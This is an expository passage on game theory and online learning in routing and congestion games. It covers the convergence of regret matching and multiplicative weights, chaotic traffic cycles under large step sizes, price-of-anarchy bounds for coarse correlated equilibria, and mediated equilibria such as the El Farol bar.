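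For two decades, it was unknown whether regret matching reaches Nash equilibria in potential games. Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues (2025) proved in *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* that regret matching+ gets within $\varepsilon$ of a Nash equilibrium in $O(1/\varepsilon^4)$ rounds, or $O(1/\varepsilon^2)$ if the players' regrets stay bounded. In early rounds, players may change their probabilities too much. But their regret totals grow whenever play is far from equilibrium, and once the totals are large, one more round's costs can change the probabilities only slightly. The steps therefore shrink without a preset schedule, and eventually every round improves the potential.

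Plain regret matching can be exponentially slower. Anagnostides and colleagues built games in which two players with identical payoffs need a number of rounds exponential in $1/\varepsilon$ before their daily play gets within $\varepsilon$ of a Nash equilibrium. The best remaining choice has negative total regret, and each successive improvement takes longer to appear. Regret still stays within its theoretical bound throughout, so the distribution of play gets within $\varepsilon$ of a coarse correlated equilibrium in about $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds.

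### Two versions of multiplicative weights

Hedge multiplies the weight of a choice with expected cost $C$ by $(1-\epsilon)^C$, which equals $e^{-\eta C}$ with $\eta=\ln\frac{1}{1-\epsilon}$. A similar rule multiplies it by $1-\epsilon C$. For small $\epsilon$ the two factors are almost equal, and researchers rarely distinguish between the rules. Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras showed in *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* (2017) that the two rules behave very differently when $\epsilon$ is large and fixed.

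The linear version lowers the expected potential in every round of every atomic congestion game, unless play is already at a resting point. Players can use different values of $\epsilon$, as long as the factor $1-\epsilon C$ is always positive. If every choice starts with positive probability and the rule's resting points are isolated, play converges to a Nash equilibrium.

The proof uses an inequality due to Baum and Eagon, which applies to any polynomial in the players' probabilities with no negative coefficients. Multiplying each probability by the polynomial's slope with respect to that probability, then rescaling each player's probabilities to sum to 1, always raises the polynomial's value, however far the probabilities move. Palaiopanos and colleagues wrote a constant minus $\Psi$ as such a polynomial. Its slope for a choice with expected cost $C$ is $1/\epsilon-C$, so multiplying by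 the slope and rescaling is exactly the linear rule.

The exponential version has no such guarantee. Consider the two drivers on two links again, with $\epsilon=1-e^{-10}$, a step size of $\eta=10$. Both start by taking link 1 with probability 0.2.

| Round | Probability of link 1, linear rule | Probability of link 1, exponential rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.834 |
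| 3 | 0.500 | 0.151 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.854 |

Under the exponential rule, both drivers end up alternating between probabilities of about 0.145 and 0.855 of taking a given link. They share a link about 75 per cent of the time, and each has an average cost of 0.876, whereas a driver who always took the same link would have an average cost of 0.75.

With unequal links, play can become chaotic. Palaiopanos and colleagues multiplied the cost of the second link by 1.4, used a still larger step, and found a cycle that repeats every three rounds. Li and Yorke proved that if a continuous rule for updating a single number has a three-round cycle, it also has cycles of every other length. Such a rule also exhibits Li–Yorke chaos, meaning that there is an uncountable set of starting points such that play from any two of them comes arbitrarily close together infinitely often but keeps moving apart again.

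Both examples require the drivers to start with exactly the same probabilities. If $x$ and $y$ are their probabilities of taking link 1, their log-odds are $\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$ and $\ln\frac{y}{1-y}$. On the identical links, each round adds $10(x-y)$ to the difference between the log-odds, so any difference grows. The sum of the log-odds stays bounded, so the drivers must end up on separate links. Near the two-round cycle, the difference more than doubles every round, and a difference of one in a million would break the cycle within about 20 rounds. The two-driver results therefore prove that cycles and chaos can occur, but not that they are likely.

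### Crowds that overshoot

A crowd of identical learners can't escape a cycle by separating, because a single number, the share $x$ of traffic on link 1, describes its behaviour. Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The route to chaos in routing games*, studied a continuum of drivers with total demand $N$. The links cost $\alpha Nx$ and $\beta N(1-x)$, so at equilibrium a share $b=\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$ takes link 1. Under Hedge with a fixed step $\eta$,

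$$\ln\frac{x_{t+1}}{1-x_{t+1}}=\ln\frac{x_t}{1-x_t}-s\,(x_t-b),\qquad s=\eta(\alpha+\beta)N.$$

When link 1 is too full, traffic moves to link 2. If $s$ is large, too much moves, and link 2 is too full the next day. The equilibrium becomes unstable once $s$ exceeds $2/(b(1-b))$, which is 8 for identical links and about 9.5 for $b=0.7$. Since $s$ grows with demand, any fixed step becomes too large if there is enough traffic.

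The average flow still converges to equilibrium. Adding up the update over $T$ days gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T(x_t-b)=\frac{1}{sT}\left(\ln\frac{x_1}{1-x_1}-\ln\frac{x_{T+1}}{1-x_{T+1}}\right).$$

The log-odds stay bounded, so the right side tends to zero whether the flow settles, cycles or behaves chaotically. Long-run regret per day does depend on the size of the swings, because it equals $(\alpha+\beta)N$ times the mean squared gap between $x_t$ and $b$.

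If the links are identical and the equilibrium is unstable, the flow ends up on a two-day cycle from almost every starting point. With unequal links, Chotibut and colleagues proved that Li–Yorke chaos always appears if demand is high enough. As demand rises in simulations with $b=0.7$, the flow goes from settling down to repeating every two days, then every four, and finally never repeating. They also proved versions of these results for more than two routes, polynomial costs, mixed types of users and atomic games with many players.

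A stable cycle can attract almost every starting point even when uncountably many others are chaotic, so a proof of Li–Yorke chaos doesn't show that a typical day's traffic is irregular.

*Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2021) extended the analysis to a large family of learning rules. Each learner chooses the probabilities that minimize a step size times the total past cost, plus a penalty that keeps every probability above zero. Hedge is the case where the penalty is negative entropy. On two links with linear costs, the average flow again converges exactly to equilibrium, and high enough demand produces chaos unless the links are identical.

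They also found behaviour that did not appear with Hedge. With one penalty and $b=0.61$, flows from one starting point settle at equilibrium, while flows from another end up in a two-day cycle or, at higher demand, in chaos. Testing whether traffic returns to equilibrium after a small disturbance would not reveal this, because a larger disturbance could send the same traffic into permanent swings.

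### Steeper costs and the factor of $2^p$

With linear costs on identical links, the swings can at most double the social cost. Piliouras and colleagues worked out in July 2026 what happens when costs are steeper. One population chooses between two identical links, and a link with a share $x$ of the traffic costs $x^p$. Hedge becomes

$$x_{t+1}=\frac{x_t}{x_t+(1-x_t)\,e^{a[x_t^p-(1-x_t)^p]}}.$$

The effective step $a$ combines the step size with the level of demand. If $N$ drivers face costs of $(Nx)^p$, then $a=\eta N^p$. For $p=1$, $a$ is half of the $s$ used above.

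Near the even split, one day of learning multiplies a small gap $x-\tfrac12$ by $1-ap/2^p$. The gap shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, so the equilibrium is stable against small disturbances when

$$a<\frac{2^{p+1}}{p}.$$

The limit is 4 for $p=1$ and 16/3, or about 5.33, for $p=3$. Above it, almost every starting point leads to a cycle in which the share on link 1 alternates between some $\sigma<\tfrac12$ and $1-\sigma$. To get from $\sigma$ to $1-\sigma$, the log-odds must rise by $2\ln\frac{1-\sigma}{\sigma}$, and Hedge raises them by $a[(1-\sigma)^p-\sigma^p]$. Hence

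$$a=\frac{2\ln\frac{1-\sigma}{\sigma}}{(1-\sigma)^p-\sigma^p}.$$

Every day of the cycle has the same social cost. Relative to the optimum, which is the even split, it is

$$2^p\bigl[\sigma^{p+1}+(1-\sigma)^{p+1}\bigr].$$

The following table works through both cases, with costs measured per unit of traffic.

| $p$ | Effective step $a$ | Share on link 1, alternate days | Cost relative to optimum | Regret per day |
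| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.24 | 0.3, 0.7 | 1.16 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 5.49 | 0.1, 0.9 | 1.64 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 9.38 | 0.01, 0.99 | 1.96 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 5.36 | 0.3, 0.7 | 1.99 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 6.04 | 0.1, 0.9 | 5.25 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 9.47 | 0.01, 0.99 | 7.68 | 0.48 |

As $a$ grows, almost all drivers take the same link as each other on any given day, and their travel time is close to 1. An even split would give each driver a travel time of only $(1/2)^p$. The ratio therefore approaches $2^p$, which is 2 for $p=1$ and 8 for $p=3$. Chotibut and colleagues had already proved the case $p=1$. The swings also grow much more suddenly with $p=3$ than with $p=1$. Raising $a$ to 13 per cent above the stability limit puts 90 per cent of drivers on one link and makes journeys more than five times as long as they need to be.

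This orbit repeats every two days, although Piliouras and colleagues in places call it chaotic. Their example of chaos uses unequal links and gradient descent. Link 2 always costs 2/3. Link 1 costs $\tfrac23x$, where $x$ is its share of the traffic, until $x$ reaches 0.7, and then its cost rises with a slope of 5. Each day $x$ changes by link 2's cost minus link 1's cost. Starting from 0.1, $x$ goes to 0.7, then 0.9, then back to 0.1. This three-day cycle implies Li–Yorke chaos.

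The average share over those three days is about 0.57, compared with 0.74 at equilibrium. Average flows match the equilibrium when costs are linear, but in general only the average costs of the two links become equal. Here each link has an average cost of 2/3, but the average cost to drivers is 0.84 because most of them are on link 1 when it is slowest.

### Why this doesn't contradict the regret theorems

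Near the extreme of the two-link cycle, a driver who follows the crowd has a cost of about 1 every day. A driver who always takes link 1 has a cost of about 1 on half the days and almost 0 on the others, which averages to about 1/2. Regret therefore grows by about 1/2 a day. The two alternating flows with probability 1/2 each don't form a coarse correlated Wardrop equilibrium, because a driver could halve their cost by committing to either link in advance.

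Hedge's regret bound allows for this because it contains a term of $\eta/8$ per round, which disappears only if the step size shrinks. At $a=9.38$ with costs between 0 and 1, this term is 1.17, well above the actual regret of 0.48. Hedge with a fixed step is not a no-regret rule in general, but on these links with $p=1$ or $p=3$, its regret per day vanishes when the step is below the stability limit, because the flow then settles at equilibrium.

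A shrinking step eventually brings $a$ below the limit, but this may take a long time. Suppose costs are linear, a link takes $M$ minutes when everyone uses it, and the step on day $t$ is $1/\sqrt t$ per minute of delay. The effective step is then $M/\sqrt t$, which falls below 4 after $M^2/16$ days. That is 625 days if $M$ is 100, and 62,500 days, or about 171 years, if $M$ is 1,000.

### Are small steps realistic?

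Chotibut and colleagues argue that slow convergence looks harmless in regret theory because the theory measures delays as a fraction of the worst possible delay. If every driver in New York took the same road, the jam might last hundreds or thousands of hours, so even a small fraction of it would be an enormous amount of time. They estimate that drivers might need hundreds of years to bring their regret down to a reasonable level. They also think that steadily shrinking the learning step models people poorly, because learning eventually almost stops.

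Some evidence supports this. Bielawski and colleagues cite experiments and econometric studies in which people's estimated learning rates were much larger than those for which the standard regret bounds are useful. Chotibut and colleagues cite simulations by Appavoo, Gilbert and Tan of 20 devices choosing among three wireless networks, in which Hedge and EXP3 failed to reach equilibrium and did worse than simple greedy choices. In a later paper, Appavoo, Gilbert and Tan attributed EXP3's poor performance mainly to how slowly it stabilizes, so large steps may not have been the cause.

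Piliouras and colleagues note that the step giving the fastest convergence, $2^p/(pN^p)$, depends on the number of drivers and the shape of the cost function, which an ordinary driver doesn't know. Drivers don't need the exact value, which is half the stability limit. With $p=1$ or $p=3$, any smaller step also leads to equilibrium, only more slowly. With much steeper costs, a step below the limit guarantees recovery only from small disturbances. For $p=6$ the limit is about 21.3, but at $a=10$ traffic that starts with 5 per cent of drivers on link 1 ends up alternating between about 1 and 99 per cent, so drivers would need a smaller step. Drivers still need some idea of how large delays can get, as do players who use the linear rule, whose factor $1-\epsilon C$ must stay positive.

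Drivers have their own reason to react more gently. At the extreme of the cycle, anyone could halve their journey time by ignoring the news and taking the same road every day. A model with a large fixed step assumes that drivers react strongly to yesterday's traffic but never notice this option. As more drivers stopped switching, the swings would shrink.

The model also assumes that everyone reacts on the same day. If instead a random tenth of the traffic redistributes itself by Hedge each day and the rest stays put, a small gap from the even split is multiplied daily by $1-\tfrac1{10}ap/2^p$, so the stability limit is ten times as high. However, Piliouras and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Bielawski and others that chaos still arises when groups of drivers learn at different rates.

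Chotibut and colleagues show that demand growing in proportion to $\sqrt t$ could keep traffic chaotic forever, even with steps of $1/\sqrt t$. For commuters, this would mean a tenfold rise in traffic between day 100 and day 10,000, or about 27 years. That is hard to imagine on an established road network, though a new online service might grow that fast.

Under regret matching+, daily play can settle without anyone knowing the scale of delays. The theorem of Anagnostides and colleagues covers smooth functions in general, including the potential of this two-link game. Suppose costs are linear and a population starts with totals of 0.08 for link 1 and 0.02 for link 2. The share on link 1 is 0.80 on the first day, then 0, 0.67, 0.55 and 0.52 over the next four days. The first shift is as large as any under Hedge, but it increases the totals so much that later shifts are smaller. Measuring delays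 in seconds instead of minutes would multiply every total by 60 and leave the shares unchanged.

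## What coarse correlated equilibria cost society

If every driver's regret vanishes, the average cost of daily traffic has an upper limit, even if traffic never settles. In an atomic game where every resource cost has the form $ax+b$, with nonnegative $a$ and $b$, the limit is 5/2 times the lowest possible social cost. This limit applies to every coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE), including those in which drivers pay pointless tolls or crowd onto one link together.

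Two groups of researchers proved the limit for pure Nash equilibria in 2005. Blum, Hajiaghayi and colleagues extended it to no-regret play in *Regret Minimization and the Price of Total Anarchy* (2008). In 2009, Roughgarden presented a general explanation of why such extensions work, which he later published in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* (2015).

### Proof of the 5/2 limit

Let $s$ be any joint choice, with load $x_e$ on resource $e$, and let $s^*$ be a joint choice with the lowest social cost, with load $y_e$. Suppose each driver considers switching alone from $s$ to their own part of $s^*$. On resource $e$, $y_e$ drivers consider such a switch, and each would meet a load of at most $x_e+1$. Adding up what they would pay,

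$$\sum_i c_i(s_i^*,s_{-i})\le\sum_e y_e\,\bigl[a_e(x_e+1)+b_e\bigr].$$

The next step uses an inequality that holds for all non-negative integers $x$ and $y$:

$$y(x+1)\le\tfrac53y^2+\tfrac13x^2.$$

Multiplying the inequality by 3 and rearranging gives $x^2-3xy+5y^2-3y\ge0$. If $y=0$, the left side is $x^2$. If $y=1$, it is $(x-1)(x-2)$, which is negative only between 1 and 2, where there are no integers. If $y\ge2$, the discriminant in $x$ is $12y-11y^2$, which is negative, so the left side is positive.

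Since $b_e$ isn't negative, $b_ey_e$ is also at most $\tfrac53b_ey_e+\tfrac13b_ex_e$. Combining the two inequalities and adding over all resources gives

$$\sum_i c_i(s_i^*,s_{-i})\le\tfrac53C(s^*)+\tfrac13C(s).$$

Roughgarden calls a game with an inequality of this form smooth, here with constants 5/3 and 1/3. The limit for any CCE follows in three lines, where $\mathbb E$ is the average over its draws:

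$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb E[C(s)]&=\sum_i\mathbb E[c_i(s)]\\
&\le\sum_i\mathbb E[c_i(s_i^*,s_{-i})]\\
&\le\tfrac53C(s^*)+\tfrac13\mathbb E[C(s)].
\end{aligned}$$

The second line follows from applying the coarse condition to each driver, with $s_i^*$ as the fixed choice. Moving the last term to the left gives $\mathbb E[C(s)]\le\tfrac52C(s^*)$.

For a history of play, the second line holds up to the drivers' regret, so

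$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^TC(s^t)\le\frac52C(s^*)+\frac32\sum_i\frac{R_i(T)}T.$$

With 100 drivers and a regret of 0.01 per round each, the last term is 1.5 in total, or 0.015 per driver.

The proof works for a wide set of equilibria because it compares obeying with a single alternative for each driver, which doesn't depend on what the others are doing. A proof that used alternatives tailored to the current traffic would cover Nash equilibria but might not cover CCE.

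### A game that reaches the limit

Christodoulou and Koutsoupias found a game with three drivers that attains 5/2. It has six roads, $g_1,g_2,g_3$ and $h_1,h_2,h_3$, and the cost of each road equals its load. Driver $i$ can take a short route, $\{g_i,h_i\}$, or a long one, $\{g_{i-1},g_{i+1},h_{i+1}\}$, where the indices wrap around, so 1 follows 3.

If everyone takes the short route, each road has one driver and each driver pays 2. If everyone takes the long route, each $g$ road has two drivers and each $h$ road has one, so each driver pays $2+2+1=5$. A driver who switched to the short route would share $g_i$ with two others and $h_i$ with one, and would pay $3+2=5$. Nobody gains by switching, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Its social cost is 15, which is 2.5 times the minimum of 6.

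Roughgarden proved that, for any set of allowed cost functions, the worst ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost over all congestion games is the same for pure Nash equilibria and CCE. A smoothness proof gives its exact value. The two ratios can differ if we also restrict the network. On parallel links with costs of the form $ax+b$, pure Nash equilibria cost at most 4/3 times the optimum. But in the CCE where two drivers each toss a coin to choose between two links whose cost equals their load, each driver's average cost is 1.5 instead of the optimal 1, a ratio of 3/2.

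The agreement also depends on measuring social cost as a sum. Suppose 100 drivers choose among 100 such links, and every day ten drivers picked at random share one random link while each of the rest has a link alone. A driver's delay averages 1.9 and would average 1.99 if the driver always took the same link, so this is a CCE. The longest delay is 10 every day, but it would be 1 if every driver took a different link. Blum, Hajiaghayi and colleagues proved that when social cost is the longest delay on $n$ links, no-regret play can lead to a social cost at least on the order of $\sqrt n$ times the optimum. The corresponding ratio for Nash equilibria grows only as $\ln n/\ln\ln n$.

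### Why infinitesimal drivers do better

In a nonatomic game, a driver who switches adds nothing to the load. The $+1$ disappears from the proof, and a simpler inequality takes over:

$$yx\le y^2+\tfrac14x^2,$$

which is true because $(y-\tfrac12x)^2$ is never negative. The constants are now 1 and 1/4, and the limit is $1/(1-\tfrac14)=4/3$. Pigou's roads attain it, with an equilibrium cost of 1 against a minimum of 0.75.

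Small players fall between the two cases. Suppose the total traffic is 1, no player controls more than $w$ of it, no route has more than $h$ roads, and no slope exceeds $a_{\max}$. Switching then raises a load by at most $w$, so every CCE has a social cost of at most

$$\tfrac43\bigl(C(s^*)+h\,a_{\max}w\bigr).$$

With 10,000 equal drivers, 20 roads on the longest route and slopes of at most 1, the extra term adds less than 0.003.

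Steeper cost functions allow more waste even without large players. For polynomial cost functions of degree $p$ with non-negative coefficients, the nonatomic ratio grows in proportion to $p/\ln p$. This bound doesn't apply to the two-day cycles whose total cost can reach $2^p$ times the optimum, because regret doesn't vanish in those cycles.

### What small errors can change

A mediator cannot improve on Wardrop equilibrium if infinitesimal drivers insist on the fastest route, but can improve on it much more than one might expect if they will accept a slightly slower one. Cheng and Jiang (2026), in *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?*, give an example with ten copies of Pigou's network in a row.

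At equilibrium, everyone takes the variable road in every copy, and the journey time is 10. If each driver instead takes the fixed road in exactly one copy, with a tenth of the traffic on each copy's fixed road, every variable road has a travel time of 0.9 and each driver's journey time is $9\times0.9+1=9.1$. This is 9 per cent less than at equilibrium, though about 1 per cent more than the 9 that a driver could achieve by using only variable roads.

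A driver who takes a slower route reduces congestion on a road that nine-tenths of the others still use. Switching back would save that driver only 0.1 over the whole journey, while the benefits to others add up across all ten copies. If the same flow recurred every day, each driver would have a regret of 0.1 per day, so drivers with vanishing regret could not sustain it.

Cheng and Jiang proved that when costs are polynomials of degree $d$ and every route in use costs at most $1+\varepsilon$ times the cheapest one, the social cost can differ from its equilibrium value in either direction by a fraction of up to $\sqrt{d\varepsilon}$, to leading order for small $\varepsilon$. With straight-line costs ($d=1$) and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the largest difference is about 10 per cent.

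The size of the change also depends on the network's shape. A network is series-parallel if it can be built by repeatedly joining smaller networks end to end or side by side. The ten copies of Pigou's network are an example. On a series-parallel network with a single origin and destination, the largest saving is about $h\varepsilon$, where $h$ is the number of roads on the longest route, and the largest increase is $\varepsilon$. Networks with a shortcut between two routes can produce changes of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ even when no route has more than three roads.

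These results compare approximate equilibria with exact ones, and they apply to fixed flows. For a CCE in an atomic game with straight-line costs, smoothness limits the damage from small errors. If obeying costs each driver at most $1+\varepsilon$ times as much as any fixed choice, the same three lines give a ratio of at most

$$\frac{5(1+\varepsilon)}{2-\varepsilon},$$

provided $\varepsilon$ is less than 2. An error of 1 per cent raises the limit from 2.5 to about 2.54.

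### How far learning can depart from Nash equilibrium

The 5/2 limit compares the worst CCE with the optimum. Monnot and Piliouras define two ratios that compare CCE with Nash equilibria in the same game. The price of learning is the social cost of the worst CCE divided by that of the worst Nash equilibrium. The value of learning is the social cost of the best Nash equilibrium divided by that of the best CCE. Both are at least 1, because every Nash equilibrium is also a CCE.

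Their results are for games with arbitrary cost tables, not for congestion games. With two players and two strategies each, the price of learning is at most 2, and no smaller bound holds for all such games. The value of learning can be arbitrarily close to 3/2, as the following costs show for large $x$. Player 1's cost comes first in each cell.

| | Player 2 chooses L | Player 2 chooses R |
| --- | --- | --- |
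| Player 1 chooses T | 0, $x-1$ | $x$, $x$ |
| Player 1 chooses B | 1, 1 | $x-1$, 0 |

The best Nash equilibria are the two cells where one player's cost is zero, and their total cost is $x-1$. If a mediator instead draws each cell except the top right with probability 1/3, the total cost averages $2x/3$ and no player gains by disobeying. For $x=100$, the total is 99 in the best Nash equilibrium and about 67 under the mediator's scheme. Monnot and Piliouras conjecture that the ratio between the two cannot exceed 3/2 in games of this size.

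Both ratios become unbounded as soon as one player has a third strategy. In one member of their family of examples, the costs are:

| | L | C | R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.02, 0.015 | 0.02, 0.5 |
| B | 0.5, 0.02 | 0.01, 0.99 | 1, 0.02 |

Both players have low costs at (T, C), but player 1 would move to B to save 0.01, which would greatly increase player 2's cost. A mediator can prevent this by recommending (T, C) 97.5 per cent of the time and (T, R) 1 per cent of the time. Player 1 can't tell these two cases apart, and moving to B would add 0.98 to player 1's cost when player 2 plays R. The mediator recommends (B, L) 1 per cent of the time and (B, R) the remaining 0.5 per cent, so player 2 has no reason to disobey either. The average total cost is about 0.05, compared with about 0.36 in the best Nash equilibrium. Shrinking the small costs further makes the ratio of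 the Nash cost to the mediated cost arbitrarily large.

Monnot and Piliouras also computed both ratios for millions of games with random costs. Many games had ratios of exactly 1, and the number of games fell quickly as the ratios rose. In ten million games with two strategies per player, the value of learning came close to 1.4 only a few times. With three strategies per player, some games had a high price of learning and others a high value, but hardly any had both, so correlation could rarely do both a lot of good and a lot of harm in the same game.

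Random cost tables lack the structure of traffic. In congestion games with costs $ax+b$ and non-negative coefficients, every CCE and every Nash equilibrium has a social cost between 1 and 5/2 times the optimum, so neither ratio can exceed 5/2.

### Why good equilibria are hard to find

Even when a much better CCE exists, finding it may be impractical. Barman and Ligett (2015), in *Finding Any Nontrivial Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Is Hard*, proved that finding a CCE better than the worst one is NP-hard for games with a short description. They work with payoffs instead of costs, and their proof uses games that players can opt out of.

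The construction starts with a game in which it is NP-hard to tell whether any joint choice has a total payoff of at least $K$. It splits the total payoff equally among all $n$ players and gives each player an extra option to leave. A player who leaves alone receives $K/n$. If several leave, each of them receives $\delta/n$, where $\delta$ is less than $K$ but at least $K/n$. Anyone who stays while somebody else leaves receives nothing.

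If everyone leaves, the total is $\delta$ and nobody gains by staying. No CCE can have a lower total, because a player who always leaves receives at least $\delta/n$. A CCE with a higher total must sometimes have everyone stay, and the total in those cases must average at least $K$, since otherwise some player would do better by always leaving. So such a CCE exists exactly when the original game has a joint choice worth at least $K$, and deciding whether it does is NP-hard.

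The modified game has a potential, so the problem is hard even in games with a potential. Barman and Ligett showed that even with an allowed error of $1/(2n^3)$, it is hard to tell whether an approximate CCE can beat the worst exact one by a factor of $1+1/n$. Unless every problem in NP has a fast randomized algorithm, no fast learning rule can guarantee that improvement in all such games.

They also found an exception for games in which each player's payoff depends only on their own choice and a short summary of everyone's choices. In these games, an algorithm can efficiently find an approximate correlated equilibrium with nearly the best total payoff. Congestion games with a small, fixed number of roads are one example, with the load on each road as the summary.

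### Costs with a negative intercept

In July 2026, Piliouras and colleagues argued that the 5/2 limit depends too much on how we write the cost functions. For example, if a machine needs 1 second for its first task and 2 seconds for each later one, including a second to reset, the total time for $x$ tasks is $2x-1$. This is positive and rising at every load that can occur, but the theorem excludes it because its intercept is $-1$. It also excludes the cost $20x-10$ of the narrow roads A and B in the three-commuter example at the start.

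The limit really does fail for such costs. If every road in the game of short and long routes costs $2x-1$, drivers who all take the short route still pay 2 each. On the long route, each pays $3+3+1=7$, and switching alone to the short route would cost $5+3=8$. The equilibrium is now 3.5 times as costly as the optimum. With costs of $x-b$, for $b$ between 0 and 1, the ratio is

$$\frac{5-3b}{2-2b},$$

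which is 11.5 at $b=0.9$ and grows without limit as $b$ approaches 1. Piliouras and colleagues proved that two players with two strategies each are enough to make the ratio unbounded.

They regard this as a practical problem because analysts often estimate cost functions by fitting curves to data, and the best fit may have negative coefficients. The requirement that no coefficient be negative excludes even more polynomials of higher degree, because they have more coefficients.

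They also point out that adding the same constant to all of a player's costs changes the ratio without changing what the player wants or learns. Suppose two drivers choose between two links, and a link costs 0.01 to a driver alone on it and 1 to a driver who shares it. If each driver picks a link by tossing a coin, each has an average cost of 0.505, about 50 times the optimum. Adding 1 to the cost of each link lowers the ratio to about 1.5, but Hedge would still choose the same probabilities.

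This sensitivity makes the ratio a poor measure of how well drivers coordinate. It may still be the right measure for a planner who cares about total travel time, since an unavoidable hour on the road is part of that total. And the failure of 5/2 doesn't leave costs like $2x-1$ without any limit. If every road's cost is a multiple of $2x-1$, the game is smooth with constants 13/5 and 2/5, because

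$$y(2x+1)\le\tfrac{13}5\,y(2y-1)+\tfrac25\,x(2x-1)$$

for all non-negative integers. Every CCE then costs at most 13/3, or about 4.33, times the optimum. The ratio becomes unbounded only if sharing a road can cost arbitrarily many times as much as having it alone.

### Worst cases that learners avoid

The second objection is that some learning rules move away from the equilibria that attain the limit. Piliouras and colleagues proved this for rules that steadily lower the expected potential in the standard worst-case examples, where they showed that these equilibria are saddles of that potential.

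The original game of short and long routes shows how extreme this can be. If the other two drivers take their long routes with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the long route costs the remaining driver $2(2-p-q)$ more than the short one. The short route is therefore strictly better unless both of the others are certain to take their long routes, in which case the two cost the same. The bad equilibrium has the highest potential in the game, 12, and the optimum has the lowest, 6.

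If three drivers use Hedge with a step size of 0.1 and each starts with a 99 per cent chance of taking the long route, that chance falls to 50 per cent after about 260 rounds. It falls below 1 per cent about 15 rounds later. So the drivers leave the bad equilibrium, but they may spend a long time near it first.

Hill, Collins and Brown (2026), in *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games*, reached a related conclusion without using learning rules. They proved that in any game that attains the worst ratio for its class, every player is indifferent between their equilibrium choice and their choice in the optimum. If players strongly prefer their equilibrium choices, the equilibrium is fairly efficient.

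Smoothness gives a simple version of this trade-off. Suppose that switching to their parts of the optimum, one at a time, would raise the drivers' costs by a total of $S$ times the social cost. For costs $ax+b$ with non-negative coefficients, the ratio is then at most

$$\frac5{2+3S}.$$

In the toll game with a toll of 0.2, obeying costs each driver 1.2 and a fixed link without the toll costs 1.5, so $S$ is 0.25. The limit falls from 2.5 to about 1.82, and the true ratio is 1.2. Hill and colleagues use a linear program that in some cases finds tighter limits for pure Nash equilibria, and their method also covers games with tolls designed to reduce congestion.

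Weighting equilibria by how often learners reach them only partly solves the problem. Piliouras and colleagues tried this for their two-player games with negative intercepts. In one family, learners reach the optimum from almost every starting point, even though the worst equilibrium can be arbitrarily bad. In another, the average cost is at most twice the optimum, but subtracting a suitable constant from the costs makes that ratio arbitrarily large.

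These results are consistent with the 5/2 theorem, which gives only an upper limit for games that satisfy its assumptions. Blum, Hajiaghayi and colleagues had already noted that a limit for a whole class of games may not be tight for a particular game. The upper limit also applies to no-regret rules that don't lower the potential, such as the scheduled rules that can hold players at any chosen CCE. Some bad equilibria also attract learners. With costs of $2x-1$, the long route is strictly cheaper for a driver whenever $p+q$ exceeds 7/4. If all three drivers start with more than a 7/8 chance of taking it, Hedge converges to the equilibrium that costs 3.5 times the optimum.

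## Payoffs other than travel cost

Much of the theory carries over at once to players who want to maximise something instead of minimising travel time. If player $i$ receives a payoff $u_i$, set $c_i=-u_i$. A distribution $\pi$ is then a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) if

$$\sum_s\pi(s)\,u_i(s)\ge\sum_s\pi(s)\,u_i(b,s_{-i})$$

for every player $i$ and every fixed choice $b$. Regret is the total payoff of the best fixed choice in hindsight minus what the player actually received, and Hedge multiplies weights by $e^{\eta u}$ instead of $e^{-\eta c}$. The gap to equilibrium is still the largest regret divided by the number of rounds, and the learning rates are the same.

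The price of anarchy doesn't carry over, because adding a constant to everyone's costs changes the ratio between the worst and best totals. Suppose each of the three commuters values the trip at $v$ minutes, so that their payoff is $v$ minus travel time. Their worst CCE takes 60 minutes in total and the best arrangement takes 40. With $v=60$, the worst CCE gives 120/140 of the best total payoff, or 86 per cent. With $v=21$, it gives 3/23, or 13 per cent.

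### Concave potentials

The collapse to Wardrop equilibrium in nonatomic games relies on a convex cost potential. For payoffs, the potential has to be concave. If each user of resource $e$ receives $r_e(x)$ at load $x$, the potential is

$$\sum_e\int_0^{x_e}r_e(u)\,du,$$

which is concave when no $r_e$ rises with load. So the collapse survives whenever company is unwelcome or makes no difference.

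When people gain from making the same choice as others, a correlated Wardrop equilibrium can produce flows that are not Wardrop equilibria. Suppose everyone chooses between two technical standards, and each user's payoff is the share of people on the same standard. In a Wardrop equilibrium, everyone is on one standard or the population splits evenly. A mediator could toss a coin each day to pick the popular standard, then assign a random 90 per cent of people to it and the rest to the other. Those who obey average $0.9^2+0.1^2=0.82$, while always using one standard averages 0.5, so the scheme is a coarse correlated Wardrop equilibrium. It is also a correlated Wardrop equilibrium, because someone assigned to either standard can infer that it is the popular one with odds of nine to one. But the flow is never a Wardrop equilibrium, because each day the 10 per cent on the less popular standard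 would gain by switching.

### The El Farol bar

The El Farol game, named after a bar in Santa Fe, has a mixture of the two effects. People like some company at the bar but dislike a crush. In the version that Koessler and colleagues take from Mitsche, Saad and Saia, staying home costs 1, and going to the bar when a share $y$ of the population is there costs

$$\max\{2-4y,\;4y-2\}.$$

Going to the bar costs 2 when it is empty or full and 0 when half the population goes, while staying home costs 1. There are three Wardrop equilibria, with a share of 0, 1/4 or 3/4 at the bar, and everyone's cost is 1 in all of them. Average cost is lowest, at 1/2, when half the population goes, but those at home would then rather be at the bar.

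A mediator can get part of the way there by keeping the bar empty on a random third of nights and sending a random half of the population on the others. People with a recommendation to go pay nothing, so they go. A recommendation to stay home is equally likely to come from an empty night or a busy one. The bar would cost 2 in the first case and 0 in the second, an average of 1, so staying home is no worse. The average cost is

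$$\tfrac13\cdot1+\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac23,$$

a third less than at any Wardrop equilibrium.

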